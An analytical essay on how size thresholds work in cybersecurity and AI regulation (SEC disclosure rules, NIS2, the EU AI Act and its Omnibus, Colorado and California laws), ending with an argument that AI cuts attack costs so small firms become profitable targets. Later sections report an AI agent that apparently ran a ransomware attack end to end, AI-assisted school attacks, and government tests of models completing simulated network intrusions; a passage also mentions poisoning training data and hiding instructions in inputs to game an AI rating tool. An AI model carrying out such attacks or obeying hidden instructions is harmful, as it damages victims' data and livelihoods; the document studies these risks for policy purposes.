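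The SEC has better evidence for giving relief to the smallest companies. In 2024, 39.7% of companies with assets of $35 million or less missed the first deadline for their annual report, compared with 11% of larger non-accelerated filers. The SEC thinks this may be because the smallest companies can afford fewer staff, and it has heard that they struggle to get auditors' attention in the busy season. This fits the theory that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, though poorly run companies may also tend to be smaller and file later.

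The SEC acknowledges, as critics of exemptions often point out, that the smallest companies account for a disproportionate share of restated accounts and fraud allegations. But it argues that investors are still better off if these companies stay public with lighter duties than if they go private, since private companies often disclose less. The number of companies filing on the SEC's domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the agency cites studies that attribute the decline partly to regulatory costs.

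Lighter terms for smaller companies could in principle bring more companies under the SEC's reporting rules, because a company can avoid those rules by never listing. How many more would list depends on how much compliance costs weigh in that decision, alongside other factors such as the growth of private funding. The argument is much weaker for NIS2, because a clinic can't escape the directive by changing who owns it.

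### What the proposal would change for cyber disclosure

The proposal would keep both cyber disclosures. The SEC does not include Item 1.05 or Item 106 in its list of what non-accelerated filers could leave out, and neither appears in Perry and colleagues' item-by-item table. This is expected, because the proposal mostly extends the terms that smaller reporting companies already have, and those companies must make both disclosures today.

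The table compares a smaller reporting company with a company that has a float of $1 billion and has been public for several years.

| | Smaller reporting company today | $1 billion company today | $1 billion company under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a material cyber incident | within four business days | within four business days | within four business days |
| Yearly account of cyber risk | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
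| Risk factors in the annual report | optional | compulsory | optional |
| Auditor's report on financial controls | compulsory for some | compulsory | optional |
| Deadline for the annual report | 75 or 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Companies with assets of $35 million or less would also get the extra month for their annual cybersecurity disclosures, because these are part of the annual report. They would still have four business days to report an incident.

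Investors could indirectly lose some information about security. Companies often describe their exposure to cyber attacks under "risk factors", the section of the annual report on what could go wrong, and most would no longer have to include that section. Many might still include it. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) notes that many smaller reporting companies do so voluntarily because risk factors can help in a lawsuit.

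The auditor's report on controls over financial reporting matters because auditors usually test who can log in to the accounting systems and change them. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026), about 1,596 companies would no longer need the report, which costs from around $100,000 to $759,000 or more a year. Those companies would still need an ordinary audit, in which the auditor must understand the relevant controls but need not give an opinion on them. The effect on security is probably small, since the tests do not cover a customer database unrelated to the accounts.

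The proposal was not yet law on 1 September 2026, when Haughey listed it among proposed SEC rules whose comment period had closed. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* (2026) notes that the SEC proposed no effective date. The SEC's worked examples use dates in January and August 2027, but only as illustrations. In November, the SEC added to its wider programme by proposing an overhaul of executive pay disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Until the SEC adopts a final rule, the $700 million threshold and the smaller reporting company category remain.

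### Attempts to repeal the four-day rule

Banks have led the opposition to the cyber rules themselves. In May 2025, banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching duty for foreign companies. In April 2026, five trade associations asked the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or else to narrow both and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). They asked for the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States (SIFMA, 2026, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

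The banks complain, among other things, that early publication can help attackers, and at least one case supports them. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the duty to file had not yet started. Threatening to report a victim to its regulator gives criminals another way to press for payment, and it works on small listed companies as well as large ones.

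The associations asked for repeal rather than an exemption based on size. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, signed the letter, but repeal would free the largest banks from the same duties.

The SEC had not proposed such a repeal by the time of Haughey's summary in September 2026. Any repeal would probably come through a rewrite of Regulation S-K, on which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments in January 2026. The SEC had received at least 80 letters by mid-May, according to the course materials *The SEC's Proposal to Simplify Filer Status & Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). Its regulatory agenda in the Federal Register includes a rule on "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", which Haughey does not expect before the middle of 2027.

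Atkins wants materiality to guide the rewrite. That could favour Item 1.05, which already depends on materiality, over Item 106, which requires a company to describe its board's oversight even in a year without an incident.

### Firms the rules do not reach

The United States has about six million firms with employees, so the 5,976 companies in the SEC's data are roughly one in a thousand of them. Almost all small businesses are private, and so are many big ones. The SEC's disclosure rules leave out private firms of every size, even a hospital chain with 20,000 staff, whereas NIS2 leaves out small firms in the sectors it covers.

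Form 8-K filings are therefore a poor measure of how often attackers hit small firms. They record incidents that mattered to investors in listed companies, so finding few small businesses in them would not mean that attackers leave small businesses alone.

A breach at a private firm can appear in SEC filings if it hurts a listed customer, because the 2023 rules cover the systems a company uses as well as those it owns. An attack on a firm like the payroll bureau would rarely be disclosed this way. Suppose the bureau were American, ransomware locked its files, and its only listed client was a manufacturer with 300 staff. The manufacturer would have to consider whether a late payday and 300 stolen bank details were material to its shareholders, and would almost certainly decide they were not. The bureau's private clients would have nothing to file. State law would probably require someone to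 warn the 5,000 people whose details were stolen, but the attack would not appear in any SEC filing.

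## The EU AI Act's relief for small firms

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers firms of every size. A firm's duties depend on what its AI system is for, or on how capable its AI model is, and small firms get relief mainly on paperwork, fees and fines.

Suppose the 12-person payroll firm builds a tool that rates its clients' employees and recommends who should get a bonus and who should lose their job. The Act treats AI that evaluates workers as high-risk, so the firm would have the same list of duties as a software company with 100,000 staff. The hospital group would have almost no duties under the Act if it used AI only to book meeting rooms. Under NIS2, the hospital group would have far more duties than the payroll firm.

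The payroll firm would be the tool's provider, meaning it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Its clients would be deployers, who use the system in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both terms cover individuals as well as companies and public bodies. The Act excludes some activities, such as military uses, scientific research and private use at home, but none of the exclusions depends on size.

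### How a system becomes high-risk

A system is high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, credit scoring, policing and the management of workers. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, is also high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

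A provider can avoid these duties if its system performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents into folders. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The payroll firm could not avoid the duties this way, because its tool profiles individual workers.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other firms build their products on. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU.

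A test based on purpose can miss risky small firms too. If the 40-person IT company let an AI agent manage its clients' computers, the agent would usually not count as high-risk under the Act, even if it held the passwords of 150 organisations.

### Paperwork, fees and fines

Much of the relief dates from 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it. The Commission consulted a panel of SMEs before proposing the regulation, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July. It is part of a campaign to simplify EU law, for which the Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten packages, on subjects from agriculture to defence.

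Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation that shows how the system complies. SMEs may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. The Omnibus gave small mid-caps the same right. The form must still cover every element that the Act requires, but the answers can be shorter.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures on 13 matters, from testing and data management to incident reports. Providers may fit these procedures to the size of their organisation. The payroll firm could make one person responsible for all 13 and keep the procedures in one short document. The firm could not skip the testing, because the paragraph that allows this adjustment also requires every provider to keep the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance.

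Article 63 goes further and lets some firms meet parts of the quality management system requirements in a simplified way. Until July 2026 it applied only to microenterprises, so the payroll firm was three people too large. The Omnibus extended it to SMEs but not to small mid-caps. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts a firm may simplify. A firm with a partner or linked company cannot use Article 63, so a start-up cannot use it if a large manufacturer holds a 30% stake.

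Article 62 mostly offers SMEs help. Governments must give them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. To get priority, an SME must have an office or branch in the EU and meet the sandbox's entry conditions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 62*. The European Commission's *Article 62* also lists tailored training. The Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027, so some countries may not have one until then.

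The same article requires lower fees for SMEs when an outside body assesses their system. This would not help the payroll firm, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessment. Providers of the rest assess themselves. The lower fees matter more to a small maker of medical devices.

The relief on fines is the easiest to measure. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reproduction of the current text, lists ceilings of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. Article 99 caps a large firm's fine at the higher of the two amounts and an SME's at the lower. The payroll firm, with €3 million of turnover, could be fined at most €90,000 for an ordinary breach instead of €15 million.

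NIS2 does not lower its maximum fines for small firms, so a firm with €12 million in turnover can face a fine of €7 million. The same firm's maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would be €360,000.

The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling on fines to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. An SME with €50 million in turnover faces a fine of at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, but if it grows into a small mid-cap with €60 million, its ceiling rises to €35 million. Legislators wanted to ease the transition from SME to small mid-cap, and they did so for ordinary breaches. They probably saw less reason to be lenient with a firm that does something the Act bans outright.

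| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | yes | since July 2026 |
| Simplified quality management | since July 2026 (microenterprises earlier) | no |
| Priority in national sandboxes | yes | no |
| Priority in any EU-level sandbox | since July 2026 | since July 2026 |
| Lower assessment fees | yes | no |
| Lower fine ceiling, most breaches | yes | since July 2026 |
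| Lower fine ceiling, prohibited practices | yes | no |

The EU may soon have two definitions of a small mid-cap. The AI Act takes its limit of 750 staff from a Commission recommendation. MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026) reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed on a separate law that would set the limit at 1,000. If that law passes and the recommendation stays the same, a firm with 900 staff would be a small mid-cap for some purposes but not under the AI Act.

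Small providers may gain as much from another change, which applies to firms of every size. Few small providers train their own models, so they need information from the model's supplier. The Act requires the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for firms that fail to do so, though suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

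Nearly all this relief works by lowering the fixed cost of compliance. In Bradford's formula, a lower fixed cost makes it worthwhile to regulate smaller firms, so the Act's approach makes sense if the forms and guidelines substantially reduce those firms' costs. If they save little, the payroll firm will bear the kind of cost that NIS2 spares firms of its size.

### Later dates and softer duties for every firm

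The duties that the simplified forms lighten do not yet apply to any firm. The Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will supervise the rules. Without standards, every provider would have to work out for itself what "robust" or "secure" means, and a 12-person firm has nobody to spare for that.

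If the payroll firm starts selling its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only once the firm significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This concession has no size test either, but it is less useful to a firm that rebuilds its product every few months.

The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy, which has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. Firms previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators justified the change partly by the burden on smaller firms, but a bank with 50,000 staff also benefits. Relief of this kind needs no size threshold, but it also lightens duties for firms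 that could easily have met them.

The Omnibus made some duties stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to one-person app developers as well as large companies.

### Security duties for small providers

None of the relief removes a security requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. For example, an attacker might corrupt the data the payroll firm's tool learns from, or an employee might hide an instruction in a self-assessment to get a top rating from the tool. The provider must guard against both in a way that suits the risk. Article 63 explicitly requires firms using simplified quality management to meet the other requirements, including Article 15.

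The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for products that contain software or connect to a network. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its requirements, the provider does not have to prove separately that the system meets the AI Act's security rules where the two overlap. This saves work without lowering the standard. The Omnibus left the rule unchanged and repeated it in the AI Act, where providers are more likely to see it.

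Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights that the system caused. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Small providers have the same deadlines.

Article 15 protects the AI system and the people it assesses, but not the rest of the provider's computers. If ransomware locked the payroll files just before payday, 5,000 people would go unpaid even if the payroll firm had complied fully with the AI Act. EU data protection law covers those files.

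Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to ensure adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief who copied a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, could run it without its safeguards. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small model providers to comply, but Article 55 applies to providers of any size. The lower fine ceiling for small firms does not cover general-purpose models either, so a small provider of such a model can face a fine of €15 million.

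### Colorado's 50-employee line

Colorado included a size threshold in its AI law, then dropped it. The 2024 law on high-risk AI systems exempted some small deployers from the heaviest duties, including a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. To qualify, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 employees and could not train the system on its own data. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have broadened the exemptions for deployers. Attempts to amend the law in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a note from the privacy group EPIC.

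In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which has no size threshold. GLACIS (2026), a vendor that publishes a guide to the law, also notes that the small-deployer exemption is gone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

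The new duties are much lighter. According to the National Law Review (2026), the law drops the most demanding obligations but extends rights to employees and job applicants. A business must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about their job, loan, home, insurance or health care. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer a human review.

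A 15-person restaurant in Denver that used the payroll firm's tool to cut a waiter's pay would therefore have to explain the cut to the waiter. The old law would have exempted the restaurant from the impact assessment, which the new law doesn't require of anyone. Applying the duty to explain to small firms fits Bradford's reasoning, because there is less to gain from exempting them when a duty costs little, and a threshold has drawbacks of its own.

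Colorado is still short of supervisors, a problem that a size threshold would have eased. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new law would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, businesses will normally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. With so little staff, enforcement will probably depend on complaints.

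### California's revenue line

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, combines capability with size. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Among these developers, it distinguishes "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

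As enacted, the law requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A laboratory with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any competitor's without having to publish how it protects the model's weights. In the EU, the same laboratory would have to secure the model adequately as soon as the model went on the market.

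### The case for each approach

Supporters of the EU's approach can point out that a worker who loses a job because of a faulty rating suffers the same harm whether 12 people or 12,000 wrote the software. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so 12 people can sell a tool to thousands of employers. An exemption for small providers might attract risky products to them, the effect Kaplow described.

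The main objection is cost. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from an association of small technology firms, reports its members' concern that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and welcomes the Omnibus as a partial remedy. The association represents firms that would pay for compliance, but the Act does have a weakness, because the number of people a system judges doesn't affect whether it is high-risk or, for the most part, what its provider has to do. If the duties cost the payroll firm €60,000 a year, it would pay €750 per worker protected with a tool that rated 80 restaurant workers, but 60 cents per worker with one that rated 100,000.

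Headcount works better for deployers, at least when employers use AI on their own staff. A firm with 40 employees can misjudge only those employees and its job applicants, which is a reasonable argument for the headcount threshold that Colorado abandoned. That argument fails for other uses the same law covered, because an online lender with 10 employees could refuse 50,000 loans a year and would have counted as small.

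The argument for California's line is that a young company should not have to hire specialists to write and maintain a detailed safety framework before it has income. Few companies are affected, since training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and the smaller ones must still report incidents. But a laboratory with 60 researchers, $3 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below the line, and its model would be just as useful to a thief as one from a company with $10 billion in sales. That laboratory could also count as an SME in the EU, because its staff and turnover are both under the limits, but it would still have to meet Article 55 in full once it released the model in the EU.

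## The case that AI makes small firms worth attacking

Nothing in NIS2, the SEC's cyber rules or the AI Act requires the 12-person payroll firm to protect its clients' payroll files. That gap does little harm if criminals rarely attack such firms, and most small firms have so far escaped a devastating attack. But that record is much less reassuring if criminals lacked the time to attack these firms than if the firms were secure or had nothing worth taking, because AI could reduce the time an attack takes.

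Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that criminals lacked the time to attack "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install security updates late. The term refers to a firm's investment in security, whatever its size. Their main example is the credit agency Equifax, which missed one old system when it installed an urgent update in 2017 and lost records on about 148 million Americans. Their argument therefore applies to small firms only to the extent that those firms neglect security.

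### Why criminals left most firms alone

Many firms neglect basic security. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures from 2025, when 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. About 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most British businesses are small, so these averages probably describe small firms better than large ones.

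A firm that spends little on security may be making a reasonable bet that nobody will attack it, or that an attack will cost it little. Murphy and Stone think firms usually won this bet because vulnerable firms far outnumbered the people able to attack them. An attack needed a skilled person at almost every stage, from choosing the victim to exploring its network. People with those skills could often earn a good living legally, and fear of arrest deterred others.

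The evidence cited for the shortage is indirect. Research on the ransomware gang Conti found that it advertised jobs requiring considerable skill and training, and experts in a RAND study took about three weeks on average to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack tool. Conti would probably have attacked more firms if it had hired more people, but the adverts don't show whether the extra victims would have been small.

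Attackers may also have held back on purpose, to avoid doing so much damage that governments would have to respond. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would last if attacks became cheaper, because there would be more attackers and they could not coordinate. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread disruption.

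### What AI changes

Murphy and Stone expect AI to do much of the skilled work, so that one criminal can attack many firms at once. They expect people with little training to join in, because an AI system can coach them or do the work itself. They also think investigators will identify fewer attackers, since an attack run by AI carries fewer traces of a person's habits and working hours.

AI also leaves firms less time to protect themselves. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals the flaw, and criminals try to exploit it before customers install the fix. The ransomware WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, two months after Microsoft released the fix. In 2025, one of the two authors needed only hours to produce working attacks on several serious published flaws with the help of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from the previous year.

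A firm that installs updates within two weeks would usually beat attackers who need three weeks to exploit a flaw, but it would lose to attackers who need a day. Murphy and Stone conclude that slow firms must do better than today's good practice just to stay as safe as they were. This supports arguments both against and for exempting small firms. An unprotected small firm becomes more dangerous to its customers, but compliance also has a higher fixed cost, because someone must be ready to install urgent updates at any hour.

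The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, says in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026) that mid-sized and smaller institutions face additional risks, for example because their security is less developed or they still use old systems. It advises them to act now by installing critical updates as fast as possible, preferably automatically, keeping at least basic logs of activity on their systems, and maintaining reliable backups. It also reminds boards that they remain responsible for security when an outside company provides it.

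The AFM is concerned that smaller institutions are easier to break into. It does not argue that criminals now prefer them, and it relies on tests of AI models and warnings from other agencies, not counts of attacks. Its warning is a supervisor's judgement about firms that already have a supervisor, whereas the payroll firm and the 40-person IT company have none for cybersecurity.

### When an attack pays

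For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth trying if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt.

Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If each attempt costs €5,000, mostly for a skilled person's time, an attack is profitable on average only when the victim is worth more than €50,000. If AI cuts the cost to €100, that threshold falls to €1,000.

The table applies this to the payroll firm and the 3,000-person hospital group, on the assumption that the hospital group is harder to break into but would pay far more.

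| | Payroll firm | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 2% |
| Payment if it succeeds | €20,000 | €2 million |
| Expected payment per attempt | €2,000 | €40,000 |
| Expected profit if an attempt costs €5,000 | −€3,000 | €35,000 |
| Expected profit if an attempt costs €100 | €1,900 | €39,900 |

The criminal saves €4,900 per attempt in both cases. This adds 14% to the already large profit from attacking the hospital and turns the loss from attacking the payroll firm into a profit.

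Ransom figures suggest that costs in this range matter. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment among those who did was $139,875. If one attempt in ten succeeded, an attempt would bring in about $4,300 on these figures. It would lose money if it cost $5,000 and earn about 43 times its cost if it cost $100. The median doesn't reflect the size of a few very large payments, so the average attempt probably earns more. But the median payment fell from $150,000 the year before, and falling payments make every attack less attractive.

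*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which the value of an attack is the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, which explains why criminals have mostly attacked software with millions of users.

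An attack pays if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost per attempt plus each target's share of the cost of the tool. Suppose a tool costs €50,000 and attacks a program that only 100 firms use, such as a booking system for one kind of clinic. Each firm's share is €500, so with €100 per attempt and a one-in-ten chance of success, the payoff must exceed €6,000. If 10,000 firms used the program, each share would be €5 and the minimum payoff would fall to €1,050. If AI cut the cost of the tool to €2,000, the minimum for the program with 100 users would fall to €1,200, almost as low as for the popular one. Firms that relied on obscure software would then lose most of the protection its obscurity gave them.

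Criminals also have to find out which victims will pay. Murphy and Stone cite a 2012 paper by Herley, who concluded that attackers choose targets where a successful break-in is very likely to bring in money. Suppose a gang gets into 100 small firms, five of which will pay, and spends €500 of labour on each firm to identify those five. That comes to €10,000 per paying victim. If software did the same work for €10 a firm, the figure would be €200.

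AI makes mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues note that mistakes cost criminals little. If a tenth of attempts fail because the AI was wrong about a flaw, the criminal loses about a tenth of the takings. They also expect AI to raise the profit per victim by basing each demand on the harm that victim would pay most to avoid. A small firm would then be worth more to an attacker, as well as cheaper to attack.

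### Why attack rates would still differ

Cheaper attacks make more small firms worth attacking, but large firms remain more attractive targets. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 small firms would yield more than €50,000 to a successful attacker, and 600 would yield more than €1,000. For large firms, suppose the numbers are 900 and 1,000. If cheaper attacks lower the minimum worthwhile payoff from €50,000 to €1,000, the number of small firms worth attacking rises twelvefold, while the number of large firms rises by a ninth. A large firm is then about 1.7 times as likely as a small one to be worth attacking, down from 18 times.

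Criminals will not attack every firm worth attacking, because someone still has to negotiate with victims, collect the money and hide where it came from, and each step risks arrest. A gang that can manage 50 extortions a year would rather extort 50 hospitals than 50 payroll firms. Small firms are more likely to attract criminals who cannot get into a hospital. Large firms are also more exposed to opportunistic attacks, because they have more computers and staff accounts.

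The case against exemptions can succeed even if small firms are attacked less often than large ones. In the earlier example, the security rule was not worth imposing on the payroll firm when its yearly chance of a breach was 10%. If the damage from a breach stayed the same, the rule would break even once that chance reached about 35%. AI would therefore have to make a breach about three and a half times as likely, which is a large increase but much smaller than the twelvefold rise in the example above.

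The criminal's payoff is also a poor measure of the damage. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. An attack on a payroll firm that would pay just €20,000 could still leave 5,000 people without their wages.

### Estimates for small and large firms

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify these effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimated how many criminals attempt it, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They made these estimates for a world with little or no AI, for the best AI of autumn 2025, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two published hacking tests.

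Two of the nine models cover ransomware, one against small and medium-sized firms and the other against large ones. In the first, more criminals attacked as AI improved, and successful attacks rose sharply. In the second, the number of attackers hardly changed, and successful attacks rose only modestly. This fits the argument from attack economics, since large firms were already worth attacking. Murray and colleagues looked for signs that AI would help criminals move from small victims to larger ones, but found no clear indication of this in ransomware.

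These results come from the opinions of human experts and of experts simulated by AI. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the model of ransomware against small firms, the nine made estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

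Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk of ransomware against small firms. The human experts expected far larger increases in total risk, in some places more than ten times as large. Comparing human estimates for small firms with simulated estimates for large firms would therefore exaggerate the gap between small and large firms.

With the AI of autumn 2025, the expected damage from ransomware against large firms fell below the level without AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder criminals at the ransom stage. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the narrow ranges the simulated experts gave, which left out rare but very costly attacks.

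Other results fit Murphy and Stone's argument less well. If AI mainly relieves criminals' shortage of labour, each criminal should attempt many more attacks. Yet the number of attempts per criminal was not the main reason for a change in risk in any of the nine models. The simulated experts expected fear of detection and a lack of infrastructure to keep criminals from running more attacks. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, although with the AI of 2025 the largest increase in risk came from amateurs sending fraudulent emails.

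For attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, while the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their study is better evidence of what informed people expect than of what will happen.

### What criminals have done with AI

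*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most AI-driven attacks on computer systems existed only as research demonstrations. Attacks that used AI to deceive people, such as fraudulent emails and faked voices, were already common.

Verizon's report covers incidents from October 2024 to November 2025 and shows how criminals used AI just before the much stronger models of 2026 arrived. The median attacker in its data used AI, or asked it for information, for 15 known attack techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. Nearly all the malware that criminals built with AI did things existing malware already did. For the median technique, Verizon knew of 55 existing programs that used it, and fewer than 2.5% of about 9,900 observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

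Criminals in 2025 were therefore mostly using AI to do familiar things faster or more cheaply. This supports the argument from cost, which does not depend on new kinds of attack. Because the methods are familiar, ordinary defences, such as prompt software updates and two-factor authentication, should still stop much of what AI helps criminals do. Small firms could close much of the gap with measures that experts already recommend, but judging by the British figures, many seem not to have adopted them.

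In an interview with the computing society BCS for *Securing the age of AI*, an official at the British intelligence agency GCHQ said that AI lets more people attempt attacks but that human capability still matters. In this view, attackers with AI "move faster, not necessarily smarter".

Since then, security companies have described attacks in which AI did much more of the work. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described an attack it named JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The target was a cloud server, a rented computer in a data centre, and the encrypted data was lost (Cawley, 2026, *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*).

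A criminal who cannot return the data has less to sell, and if this happened often, victims would learn not to pay, which would lower the payoff in the economic model. But victims would still lose their data, so an incompetent AI attacker can do as much harm as a competent one while earning less.

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware campaign that the security firm Bitdefender investigated. A person ran some parts of the attack and an AI agent ran others, a combination the firm had not seen before. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) attributes the campaign to a ransomware group called 3AM. Schools resemble small firms in that they hold personal data on many people and often have little money for security.

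Two cases show that such attacks happen and that some victims are modest organisations. They do not show how common the attacks are, and both accounts come from companies that sell protection. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, published in October 2026, gives a figure, but a link to AI could mean anything from a polished email to a fully automated break-in, so the 84% is a poor guide to how many attacks AI made possible.

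### How far AI can attack on its own

Government tests measure the models' abilities more carefully. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

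AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but the test did not include gaining that access. The simulated network also had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. These omissions make the test a poor guide to an attack on the hospital group, which has people monitoring its systems. They matter less for the payroll firm, which has no one doing so, though it may still have some protection from ordinary antivirus software and the safeguards in rented online services, which work without security staff.

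The models have also improved quickly. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet as good as human experts at finding and using flaws. A year later, the best models could complete AISI's hardest short tasks, which typically need ten or more years of experience.

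AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An expert charging €100 an hour would cost €2,000 for the same 20 hours. Even at $85, the AI is over twenty times cheaper, though the worked example above assumed a fiftyfold fall. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because these cheaper models typically stopped partway through the attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others.

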